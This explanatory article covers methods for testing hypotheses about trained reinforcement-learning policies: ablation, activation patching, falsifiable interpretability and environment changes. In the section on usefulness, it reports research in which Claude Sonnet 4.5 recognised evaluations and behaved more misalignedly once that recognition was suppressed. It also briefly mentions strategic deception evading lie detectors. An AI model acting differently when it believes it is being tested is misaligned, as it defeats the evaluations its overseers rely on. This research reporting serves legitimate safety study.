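# Studying Trained Reinforcement Learning Policies with Hypotheses and Controlled Experiments

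## Trained policies and the ways to experiment on them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. It has produced systems that play Atari games, Go and StarCraft, and systems that control robots. Training yields a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. In modern systems, a neural network computes that rule. No programmer wrote it, so a policy can perform well without anyone knowing how it chooses. Researchers can investigate by changing the agent's surroundings or part of its network, predicting what the agent will do, and comparing the prediction with the result. *How Do You Act?* (Meyes, Schneider and Meisen, 2020) proposed studying artificial networks in this way, as neuroscientists study brains.

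### How training produces a policy

In the standard formulation, which Jensen (2023) sets out in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, the environment is in some state s at each time step. The agent takes an action a, and the environment answers with a reward r and a new state. The policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory τ. The probability of a trajectory is

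p(τ) = p(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ).

The agent controls only the factor π. The return is the total reward of an episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Many training algorithms discount later rewards, but researchers usually drop the discount when they evaluate the trained agent. Jensen's example is a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for walking off the cliff, and loses 1 for every other move. At first it falls often, but over many episodes it learns to take the shortest safe route.

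A policy's network consists of simple units arranged in layers. As Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, each unit multiplies its inputs by connection weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. The first layer receives the observation, and the last gives a probability or an estimated value for each action, or the action itself. Meyes and colleagues' agents, which balanced poles and swung up pendulums, had two layers between the first and last, with 400 and 300 units. Training changes the weights. The weights normally stay fixed afterwards, and only the activations vary from step to step.

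### What a high return leaves open

Return summarizes an episode in one number, and very different policies can have the same return. Expected return doesn't measure what a policy would do in states the agent never reaches. If two input features vary together throughout training, a policy that relies on either one also takes the same actions during training.

Both problems arose in the Atari game Pong. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained an agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most affect the network's output. As the ball approached the agent, the maps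 highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent was exploiting a fully predictable game with a precise series of moves. Saliency maps alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. The 2024 overview *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* cites studies in which they were misleading and treats them only as a source of hypotheses.

Changing the opponent gave firmer evidence. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball often won with the full 21 points. The same agents did no better than random play against a human, or against an opponent that tracked the ball only on its approach. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse et al., 2024) gives the likely reason. The built-in opponent constantly follows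 the ball, so an agent can steer by the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes an agent that did this and achieved the maximum score, so scores alone would not have revealed the behavior.

Language-model agents can pick up similar shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning learned to choose tools by superficial cues in the prompt, but this effect largely disappeared when the cue and task appeared together less than about 80% of the time. The return curve also does not show when a policy has stopped changing. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) described agents by logical rules at successive points in training. In one task, the rules stabilized before the return did, and the method also detected changes in policies after the return had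 levelled off.

### Counterparts in neuroscience

Neuroscientists ask how an animal's brain produces its behaviour, and most of their methods have a direct equivalent for networks.

| Method | With an animal | With a trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Observe behaviour | Watch and score what the animal does as conditions vary | Collect trajectories and analyse them |
| Record | Measure the firing of neurons with electrodes | Save the activations at every step |
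| Damage | Destroy tissue (a lesion), or silence it with cold, drugs or light | Set activations to zero (ablation) |
| Stimulate | Drive neurons with current or light | Set activations to a chosen value |

Observing an agent's behavior requires no access to its network, and *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studies agents this way. Working on a network differs from working on a brain once the experimenter looks inside. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), twelve laboratories pooled recordings of 621,733 neurons from 139 mice, with each animal supplying only a small part of the total. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (2026), Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues used two of the newest probes to record 3,072 channels at once, in a brain of tens of millions of neurons. Partial recording is a serious handicap.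 In *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings* (2019), researchers treated an artificial network as if it were a brain and could not recover its function from a small, fixed subset of its units, even for a simple task.

Damage to a brain is also hard to confine. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) compares methods for inactivating the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes sound. A lesion is permanent and may cause connected regions to degenerate. Cooling wears off within about an hour but can spread through blood vessels to neighbouring tissue. Optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, works within milliseconds but may silence only some of the cells. The animal can also recover, relearn the task or find another way to solve it.

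Experiments on artificial neural networks avoid most of these problems. Olah (2021), in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, pointed out that researchers can record every unit without noise, on as many inputs as they like, and can read all the weights. Other laboratories can study an identical copy. Ablation takes a line of code, and deleting that line restores the network. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, judged that this access far exceeds what biologists have even for the worm *C. elegans*, one of the simplest animals with a nervous system. Lindsay also concluded that researchers with complete data can still fail to find a satisfying explanation, and that they can't then attribute the failure to missing data.

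Many policies draw their actions at random and many environments contain chance events, so runs of the same experiment can differ. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026), researchers disrupted one of two groups of neurons in a robot's network and compared runs with the same seed and training history, so the runs differed mainly in which group was disrupted.

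### Interventions and their effects

Recording shows which activations accompany which behaviour. To learn whether an activation contributes to the behaviour, the experimenter has to change it. Let h stand for the activation under study and v for a value that the experimenter picks. The notation do(h = v), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means overwriting h with v while the rest of the network computes as before. The effect of this intervention on the return is

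E[return | do(h = v)] − E[return],

where E stands for the average over episodes.

E[return | do(h = v)] can differ greatly from E[return | h = v], which is the average return over episodes in which h happened to equal v. Suppose half of all episodes are easy and have a return of 10, while the other half are hard and have a return of 2, so the average is 6. A unit's activation h is 1 in easy episodes and 0 in hard ones, but no downstream computation uses it. Episodes with h = 1 average 10, which is 4 above the mean, because h correlates with easy episodes. Forcing h to 1 in every episode leaves the average at 6, so the unit has no effect on the return.

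In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often blur this distinction. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, may show that one can read a property off a network without showing that the network uses it. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this mostly to unsettled vocabulary, since a verb such as "encodes" sounds causal whether or not the author meant it to.

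The choice of v is part of the hypothesis. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that zero has no special meaning inside a network, and the layers downstream may never have received it. An average over many inputs is somewhat safer. A third option is resampling, also called activation patching, in which v is the activation that the same network produced on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run, and checks whether the answer moves towards Paris. For a policy, the experimenter must also state when h is overwritten, because overwriting it at a single step is a different intervention from overwriting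 it throughout an episode.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if putting it in place produces the behaviour while everything else stays the same. Lesions and ablations test necessity, and stimulation tests sufficiency. Slonina and colleagues describe an experiment in which stimulating one auditory area with current pushed a monkey's judgements of a sound towards the category those cells responded to most, while the same stimulation of a neighbouring area did not.

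Neither property implies the other, and Heimersheim and Nanda show why with two small circuits. Suppose an agent jumps only if unit A signals a gap ahead and unit B signals firm ground. Switching A off in a run where both signals are on stops the jump, so A was necessary. Switching A on in a run where both are off does nothing, because B is still off. If instead either signal is enough for a jump, the results reverse. Switching A off changes nothing, because B is still on, while switching A on produces a jump. An experimenter who runs only one of the two tests can therefore miss a component that matters. The same problem weakens the rule in *PatchLens* that an unchanged answer means the relevant information is elsewhere, since the copied activation may carry half of what the answer needs.

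The same difficulty arises in brains. In a cooling experiment that Slonina and colleagues review, animals showed the full deficit in locating sounds only when researchers silenced two adjacent areas together. A network with fixed weights cannot relearn after damage as an animal can, but it may still contain redundant components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on language models in which other components compensated for about 70% of an ablated component's contribution within the same forward pass. So a small ablation effect is poor evidence that a component normally contributes little.

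Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard for necessity. An average change over many inputs shows that an edit can shift behaviour. But calling a component necessary on a particular occasion is a claim about what would have happened then without it, and has to specify what else stays fixed. Simulated agents make such claims easier to test because the experimenter can replay the same episode from the same seed with the component removed, though the result still depends on what replaces it.

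### The closed loop

Botvinick and colleagues stress that a policy's actions affect its inputs at the next time step. This differs from an image classifier, whose next picture doesn't depend on the label it gave the last one. If an edit changes one of the policy's actions, the agent reaches a different state and observes something else, which changes activations throughout the network, including those the experimenter didn't edit.

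Small effects add up quickly in such a loop. Suppose an edit alters the action on 2% of steps, independently at each step. The chance of at least one altered action in a 100-step episode is then 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. This result depends on that independence. If the altered actions were clustered, with 20 in every tenth episode and none in the others, the rate per step would still be 2%, but only 10% of episodes would change. The 2% rate may also change after the first altered action, because the agent can then reach states where the edit alters its actions more or less often.

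An edited policy resembles an imperfect imitator of the original, and research on imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's recorded actions, shows how far an imitator's error can grow. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) compare the imitator's error on the expert's own states with its error when it acts for itself. Earlier theory had shown that for discrete actions, such as moves on a board, the second error exceeds the first by at most a polynomial factor in the length of the episode. They proved that for continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, the factor can be exponential if the imitator is smooth and deterministic, even in systems where disturbances die away on their own. These are worst cases for learned imitators, and they do not predict what a given edit will do. In one of their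 simulations, random control inputs caused larger errors at first than the learned policies did, but those errors never accumulated, and the random inputs did better over the whole run.

A changed path doesn't always mean a lower return, either. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) started simulated walking and running bodies from states only 10⁻⁴ apart and found that their trajectories drifted far from each other under trained policies, though they could still stay within a region of high reward. In some simpler environments, the trajectories came together again. In Jensen's grid, a step away from the cliff adds a short detour that loses one point per move, while a step over the edge turns a gain of 50 into a loss of 100.

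A per-state measure shows what an activation contributes to single decisions. The experimenter takes a fixed set of states, usually ones that the unedited policy visited, and measures how often editing the activation changes the action or how much it shifts the probabilities π(a|s). A whole-episode measure shows how much the agent's success depends on the activation, accounting for any chance to recover from a mistake. The experimenter runs the edited policy through whatever states its own actions lead to, and compares returns or how often the agent reaches its goal. An edit that changes many harmless decisions has a large per-state effect but little effect on the whole episode, while the opposite is true of an edit that changes only one step at a cliff's edge.

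## Arguments for and against studying policies as neuroscience studies brains

Researchers usually judge an agent by its total reward, or by a rating such as Elo in chess. Meyes and colleagues argued that such scores give too little reason to trust an agent, so experiments on its network are necessary even though they take far more work. Training that maximizes only reward often leaves unwanted habits in the policy, for example in simulated walking. They questioned whether anyone could trust an agent, in a use such as autonomous driving, without understanding how its behaviour arises from the parts of its network. They proposed studying a trained network empirically, as neuroscientists have studied brains since David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on single cells in the cat's visual cortex in the 1950s. *Zoom In* (2020), which a team at OpenAI had published a month earlier, also took the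 natural sciences as its model and made specific claims about networks that others could test.

Meyes and colleagues hoped to establish a standard of falsifiability for such research, meaning that some possible observation would count against each claim. "The agent will drop the pole if we switch off these units" meets that standard, whereas "the network has learned to balance the pole" is compatible with almost anything a researcher could find inside a network that balances poles. They did not specify what the standard would require, and planned to develop it by repeating their study on more networks and tasks. Their results show why the details matter. They predicted low returns when units tracked the agent's actions closely, found a low return where units hardly tracked them at all, and extended the hypothesis to cover both cases. Each time a hypothesis is extended to fit an unexpected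 result, it rules out fewer outcomes, so the extended version needs a new test.

They also thought neuroscientists could use artificial networks as a test bed. Neuroscientists have trouble reproducing results, because brains differ greatly and most studies use few animals. They could run large studies on networks first and then repeat the promising ones in animals. Two years later, Lindsay similarly argued that neuroscientists should test their common analysis tools on artificial networks, because they depend on these tools but have little evidence that the tools quickly identify what matters in a circuit. Barrett, Morcos and Macke, in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that brains are substantially more complex than deep networks. A tool that fails on a simple network will probably fail on a brain too, but one that works on the network may still fail on the brain.

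### Obstacles to falsifiable research

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, worked out in more detail what a falsifiable hypothesis about a network looks like. They thought that interpretability, the study of how trained networks reach their outputs, relied too much on intuition, and they used an example from statistics to show how intuition can mislead. Nearly all of the mass of a bell curve in many dimensions lies in a thin shell far from the centre, but people expect most of it to lie near the centre, as it does in the familiar one-dimensional curve. The activations of a 400-unit layer form a point in 400 dimensions. If each activation followed a standard bell curve independently, the point's distance from the centre would almost always be about 20, give or take one or two.

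They named five obstacles to better research. The main one is that too few hypotheses state which results would support or contradict them. Pictures make this worse, because a striking image makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is accurate. Researchers also adopt methods without checking that the methods reflect the network under study. They often inspect a few examples by eye instead of measuring, which lets them pick examples that suit them, even unintentionally. Finally, they seldom run experiments to test whether an explanation helps the people it is for.

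Saliency maps illustrate most of these problems. Leavitt and Morcos describe a study in which several saliency methods produced nearly the same maps before and after researchers randomized the network's weights. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and they looked right because people also find edges important. In another study, people who saw saliency maps for a network that answered questions about images predicted its answers no better than people who did not, though a later study found a weak improvement.

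### From a very weak hypothesis to a strong one

A feature-selective neuron responds more to one feature of the input, such as a curve, than to others. Leavitt and Morcos took the idea that these neurons matter to a network and improved it in three steps.

The very weak version is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function". No evidence could count against this claim, and its denial is equally vague, because nobody has said what being a "foundation" involves.

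The weak version predicts that researchers should find selective neurons if selectivity is important. This prediction could turn out false, but it includes no baseline for how many selective neurons would occur by chance, and a network could contain them without depending on them.

The average version specifies a causal role, an experiment and a predicted result. If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy on test images, ablating selective neurons should lower that accuracy.

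The strong version predicts where the damage will appear and how large it will be, and it includes a rival hypothesis. If the network depends on individual selective neurons, ablating those selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to each neuron's selectivity. Under the rival hypothesis, the network depends on features spread over many neurons, so removing the combined pattern that represents curves should lower accuracy more than ablating single neurons does.

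A little algebra shows how closely related the two experiments are. Let h be the list of a layer's activations and let u be a list of the same length, scaled to length 1, that describes the pattern for curves. The experimenter removes the pattern by replacing h with

h′ = h − (h · u)u,

where h · u measures how strongly the pattern is present. If u has a 1 for one neuron and 0 for all the others, the formula sets that neuron to zero, which is ordinary ablation. So the rival hypotheses disagree about which u does the most damage. A fair comparison also has to take account of how much activity each edit removes, since a pattern across the whole layer can carry much more than one neuron.

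Leavitt and Morcos write that the strong version separates necessity from sufficiency, but both of its experiments remove activity, so they test only necessity. The strong version does distinguish between two accounts of what the network depends on, which the average version cannot do.

### The same steps for an invented navigation agent

A similar sequence works for a policy. The agent and all the numbers in this example are invented. The agent crosses a simulated warehouse to reach a charging pad. Its network takes an overhead view of the floor as input, and one layer has 500 units. During training, the pad was always somewhere along the outer wall.

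- **Very weak:** "The agent knows where the pad is." If the agent misses the pad, a defender can reply that it knew the location but moved badly.
- **Weak:** "If the agent uses the pad's direction, the activations of some units will vary with that direction." At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 25 of the 500 units would pass by chance. The pad is also visible in the input, so some units might track its direction even in an untrained network.
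- **Average:** "If the 20 units that track direction best are necessary, zeroing them will make the agent reach the pad less often." Zeroing any 20 units might do the same.
- **Strong:** The experimenter writes down three rival accounts and what each one predicts for the same experiments.

| Experiment | The 20 units carry the direction | The whole layer carries the direction | The agent just follows the outer wall |
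|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the 20 units, and compare with zeroing 20 others of similar average activation | Success falls at least 30 percentage points further | Little difference | Little difference |
| Remove the direction's pattern from the whole layer | Success falls about as far as after zeroing the 20 units | Success falls much further than after zeroing the 20 units | Little change |
| Copy the 20 units' activations from a run with the pad on the opposite side | The agent heads for the opposite side | The agent still heads for the pad | The agent keeps following the wall |
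| Move the pad to the middle of the floor | The agent goes to the pad | The agent goes to the pad | The agent misses the pad |

Moving the pad is the easiest of these experiments because it requires no access to the network, and it could rule out wall-following without the others. It would not show where in the network the direction is. The experimenter has to set the 30-point threshold before seeing any results, and it should be well above the differences expected by chance. With 200 episodes in each condition and a success rate near 80%, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about 4 points.

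Copying the activations tests whether they can mislead the agent. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes this among three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. First, a probe must be able to read the property from the activations. Second, removing that information must harm the network's performance. Third, inserting activations from another input must make the network mistake one case for another. The weak hypothesis about the warehouse agent covers only the first condition, the average one covers the first two, and the strong one covers all three.

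### Falsifiable claims that explain little

A claim can be falsifiable and still trivial. "The agent will fail if we zero all 500 units" could turn out false, but every account of the agent predicts that failure. A result supports a hypothesis over its rival only to the extent that the result is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if the rival is. If those probabilities are 95% and 90%, observing the result multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If they are 80% and 10%, the odds are multiplied by 8, even though the hypothesis predicted the result less confidently than in the first case.

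Claims that something exists in a network have a similar weakness. Leavitt and Morcos describe a network trained to predict text, in which researchers found a neuron that tracked whether the text's sentiment was positive or negative. When other researchers ablated that neuron, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Redundancy might explain this, so Leavitt and Morcos tried another approach with image classifiers. During training, they penalized neurons for responding differently to different classes of image. The networks performed about as well without this selectivity, and sometimes better. So networks do not need to learn it, though a network that has learned it in ordinary training may still use it. For contrast, they cite researchers who found groups of units in an image generator and showed that changing them controlled whether windows or people appeared in the picture.

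Successful predictions are not enough for a causal explanation if they come only from observation. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, a column on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, describes a causal explanation as a prediction that still holds when someone intervenes.

Failed predictions are also open to interpretation. If zeroing the 20 units in the warehouse agent has no effect, a defender of the hypothesis can say that other units compensated, or that zero was a bad choice of replacement value. Leavitt and Morcos ask researchers to establish whether a result comes from the network or from the method. One way is to include a control with a known answer, such as an edit that must harm the agent if the method works. Without such controls, researchers can defend a seemingly falsifiable hypothesis against any result.

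### Reading the algorithm from the weights

Neuroscientists experiment partly because they cannot see how a brain is wired. Researchers who study neural networks have every weight, so perhaps they could skip the experiments. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* claims that, with enough effort, one can read algorithms off the weights. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the task to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the program and the network's architecture as the machine that runs it. This search for the internal parts and steps that produce a network's behaviour is called mechanistic interpretability.

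Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that knowing all the parts is not the same as understanding the whole. The variables that would explain a network's behaviour are usually not single neurons or weights. Researchers have to propose these variables and test them, as physicists did with subatomic particles. Even the small networks Meyes and colleagues studied have 120,000 weights between their two middle layers.

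Someone who reads an algorithm from the weights can also get it wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts validating descriptions as a step in reverse-engineering. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* mentions a test in which researchers wrote a large part of an image network by hand and spliced their version into the original. If they had misunderstood that part, the network should have performed worse.

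A policy's weights are also only part of the system, because the states that the agent reaches depend on the environment too. The same weights could take the warehouse agent to its pad in one building and send it around the walls forever in another. The objection is still partly right, because when researchers can read an algorithm from the weights, it applies to inputs that nobody has tested, whereas an ablation covers only the episodes in which someone ran it.

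### Neuroscience's own record

Neuroscientists have used lesions, recordings and stimulation for decades without explaining how a brain works, which makes their methods a questionable choice for studying policies. *Trading places* makes this criticism of both fields. In the worst case, a researcher may have to silence many combinations of neurons to understand a circuit completely, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the network. A layer of 300 units has 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Interventions can also create "localization illusions", in which silencing or stimulating some neurons changes behaviour in the expected way even though the function is not located in them. The column adds that neuroscience's tools have failed even on circuits of modest complexity.

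Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and doubt that networks have mechanisms simple enough to find. Meteorologists do not track single molecules, and psychologists do not add up the contributions of single neurons. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. An explanation that short leaves out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. In the language model BERT, the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron seemed to share a theme, but the theme disappeared with a different set of sentences. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, and these did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

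Only a complete account of a circuit takes an exponential amount of work. Testing a hypothesis takes much less, because the hypothesis specifies a few interventions in advance. Four were enough to distinguish the three accounts of the warehouse agent. Localization illusions are harder to dismiss. They can't be ruled out by one intervention having the predicted effect, which is a good reason to require several different tests and a rival for each hypothesis.

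The failures in BERT and Chinchilla are less damaging to falsifiable research than they look, because in both cases somebody checked a claim against new data and found its limits, which is how the method should work. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend starting from higher-level properties. They favour representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. Claims about these patterns are as testable as claims about single neurons. Neuroscientists have moved in a similar direction. According to *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), they have found that the responses of single neurons often can't explain a computation on their own, and they now combine them with behaviour, wiring and the activity of whole populations. A hypothesis can also be about behaviour alone, such as "the agent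 follows the outer wall", and can then be tested without examining any neurons.

The point about unusual cases still holds despite these replies. A short hypothesis about a policy will miss exceptions, so researchers should state the conditions under which they tested it and limit their claims to those conditions.

### Exploration before hypotheses

Someone who has never looked inside a network may not know what to test. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of dogs, which might detect a head, an ear, a patch of fur, or something unrelated that often appears with dogs. Since nobody knows the full range of functions a neuron might perform, researchers cannot simply choose two hypotheses and design an experiment to separate them. *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, by Olah and Jermyn, adds that young sciences usually begin with qualitative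 discoveries. Biologists discovered cells long before doctors counted white blood cells, and the lines in chemical spectra became a quantitative tool only after Niels Bohr connected them to the behaviour of electrons. The essay reserves the term "Cargo-Cult Science" for papers that rigorously measure a metric without showing that it corresponds to anything of interest.

Leavitt and Morcos accept most of this. They call intuition an indispensable first step and object only when researchers stop there. Researchers can explore safely as long as they don't test a hypothesis on the same observations that suggested it. Suppose a researcher looks at 100 patterns in a network's activations, none of them real, and each has a 5% chance of appearing significant. The chance that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. If the researcher then tests the best-looking pattern on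 new data, it has only a 5% chance of appearing significant again. New data are easy to collect from a simulated agent. Researchers can run new episodes to check whether the pattern holds for the same network, then retrain from different seeds to check whether it holds for other networks.

Exploratory tools need checking too. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* recommends feature visualization, in which a program starts from random noise and adjusts the image until it excites a neuron as much as possible. The method establishes a causal link, since whatever appears in the image is there because it excited the neuron. But it can mislead. Leavitt and Morcos repeat the example of a neuron that responds to images of static, for which the method may produce a plain grey square that looks nothing like the images that excite the neuron most.

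### Usefulness as the test

Some researchers would judge explanations by what people can do with them. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explained why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team had been disappointed by its progress and now measures its work by proxy tasks, concrete problems on which success would be evidence of progress towards making future AI systems safe.

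In one of Nanda's examples, from the AI company Anthropic, researchers needed only a partial understanding of a model to find a flaw in the company's existing tests. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no misaligned behaviour in these tests, but it was also good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, obtained from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

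The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also supports the pragmatic view. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's activations as combinations of a small number of features, in the hope that people can interpret each one. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these tools reproduced the original activations, but learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on the features would handle unfamiliar data better. The prediction mostly failed, and the team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders.

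This story also shows the value of falsifiable hypotheses, which Nanda treats as compatible with aiming for usefulness. When a project aims at understanding, its proxy task can be to test a falsifiable prediction. For example, if a single direction in a language model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. Without such tests, a useful result can also mislead. Nanda says a central difficulty in experiments like the one on Sonnet 4.5 is showing that the change in behaviour came from reduced awareness of testing and not from a side effect of the edit. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly argues that an explanation which fails when someone intervenes gives no reliable means of control, however plausible it sounds.

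A proxy task can also lose its connection to the goal. A lie detector that recognizes only open admissions of lying would pass a benchmark made of such admissions but miss strategic deception. Nanda tells researchers to check for such failures regularly. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply that mostly agrees with the new approach, objects that this advice gives them no way to notice when a proxy has stopped working. Another reader doubted that anyone can plan important discoveries around their uses, since Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen what their theories would change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue it. It recommends exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that can confirm the findings. It also reports that Jack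 Lindsey's successful team at Anthropic explores more freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check.

If adding a steering vector makes a robot safer, that is enough for an engineer, but a scientist who wants to know how the policy works still has to find out whether the unedited policy uses the same pattern. An edit can produce a behaviour through a mechanism that the network never uses on its own.

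### How far researchers have adopted the standard

Some researchers now include falsifiability in their definition of the field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restrict mechanistic interpretability to explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation is about the network itself and not a larger system built around it. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network rather than convenient fictions, and a causal-mechanistic one traces the steps from cause to effect without gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss these three terms but not what makes an explanation falsifiable, so a researcher can't use their definition to decide whether a given hypothesis qualifies.

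Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness more exactly, calling an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Matching the network's outputs is not enough, because two programs can produce the same outputs by different means. A wall-following program, for example, might reproduce every route the warehouse agent took in training and still fail this test. They add that the required precision depends on what the explanation is for. An experimenter would therefore have to choose the precision before deciding whether a match is close enough.

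*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a 2024 conference paper, introduced formal statistical tests for circuits, the small subnetworks that researchers think are responsible for particular abilities of language models. Six published circuits passed the tests to varying degrees.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) build directly on Leavitt and Morcos. They want researchers to evaluate models with explanations as well as benchmarks, which they argue requires claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In one of their examples, a program that translates English into Spanish has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that every doctor in its training data is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that leads to the masculine "el" might then detect either doctors or men. The program is biased if the neuron detects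 doctors, but may not be if it detects men. Only sentences that break the association, such as those about female doctors, can show which it detects, because the two readings predict different results for them.

Lee and colleagues think that research on causes and mechanisms comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than attention maps and other visualizations do. But they still find common faults in it: editing one feature often changes several behaviours, the same edit works on some inputs and not on similar ones, and several different features can appear to control the same behaviour. They rated four families of methods, and none met all three of their criteria. Linear probes and similar classifiers did best, clearly passing on reproducibility and getting a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility, and attention maps failed all three. These are one group's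 judgements of whole families, so a study may be better or worse than its family's rating, depending on how carefully it was done.

The most recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the field's standards as still evolving. It proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms and lists pragmatic research and the pursuit of complete understanding as separate orientations, each with its own goals and assumptions.

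## Experiments that change the environment

An experimenter can test a hypothesis about a policy by changing the agent's environment and observing its behavior, without examining its network. The simplest of these experiments separate two features that always occurred together in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies to a coin at the far right. During training, heading for the coin earned the same reward as heading for the end of the level. The paper then moved the coin to random places, and the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

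An agent that pays no attention to the coin will still run into it sometimes. To account for this, the researchers calculated how often the agents would have missed the coin if it had been invisible. The agents missed the visible coin less often than that, so it had some influence on them. More varied training reduced the problem. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

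### A simulator and a causal model

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, developed a general procedure for such experiments. Their analyst doesn't look inside the network, but has full control over a simulator that contains both the agent and its environment. At each time step t the world has a state w and the agent has a memory m, and they exchange an observation o and an action a:

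wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)  oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)

mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)  aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

All the randomness comes from the seed ω. With ω fixed, the analyst can rewind a run to any step, change something and let it continue. If the analyst changes the state at step 50, the new run shares its first 49 steps with the original, so any later difference is due to the change. The analyst can also create events that would never occur otherwise, such as lava appearing next to the agent.

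The analyst then builds a causal model that contains only the few variables in the hypothesis and specifies which of them may affect which. The analyst estimates the model's probabilities from many simulated runs. Déletang and colleagues began with a flat prior, which treats all outcomes as equally likely before there are any data. With two possible outcomes, n successes in n runs then give an estimated success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), so an agent that succeeds in all 250 of 250 runs gets 0.996 instead of 1. The analyst can use the finished model to calculate probabilities for associations, P(X = x | Y = y), for interventions, P(X = x | do(Y = y)), and for counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a given run if Y had been different.

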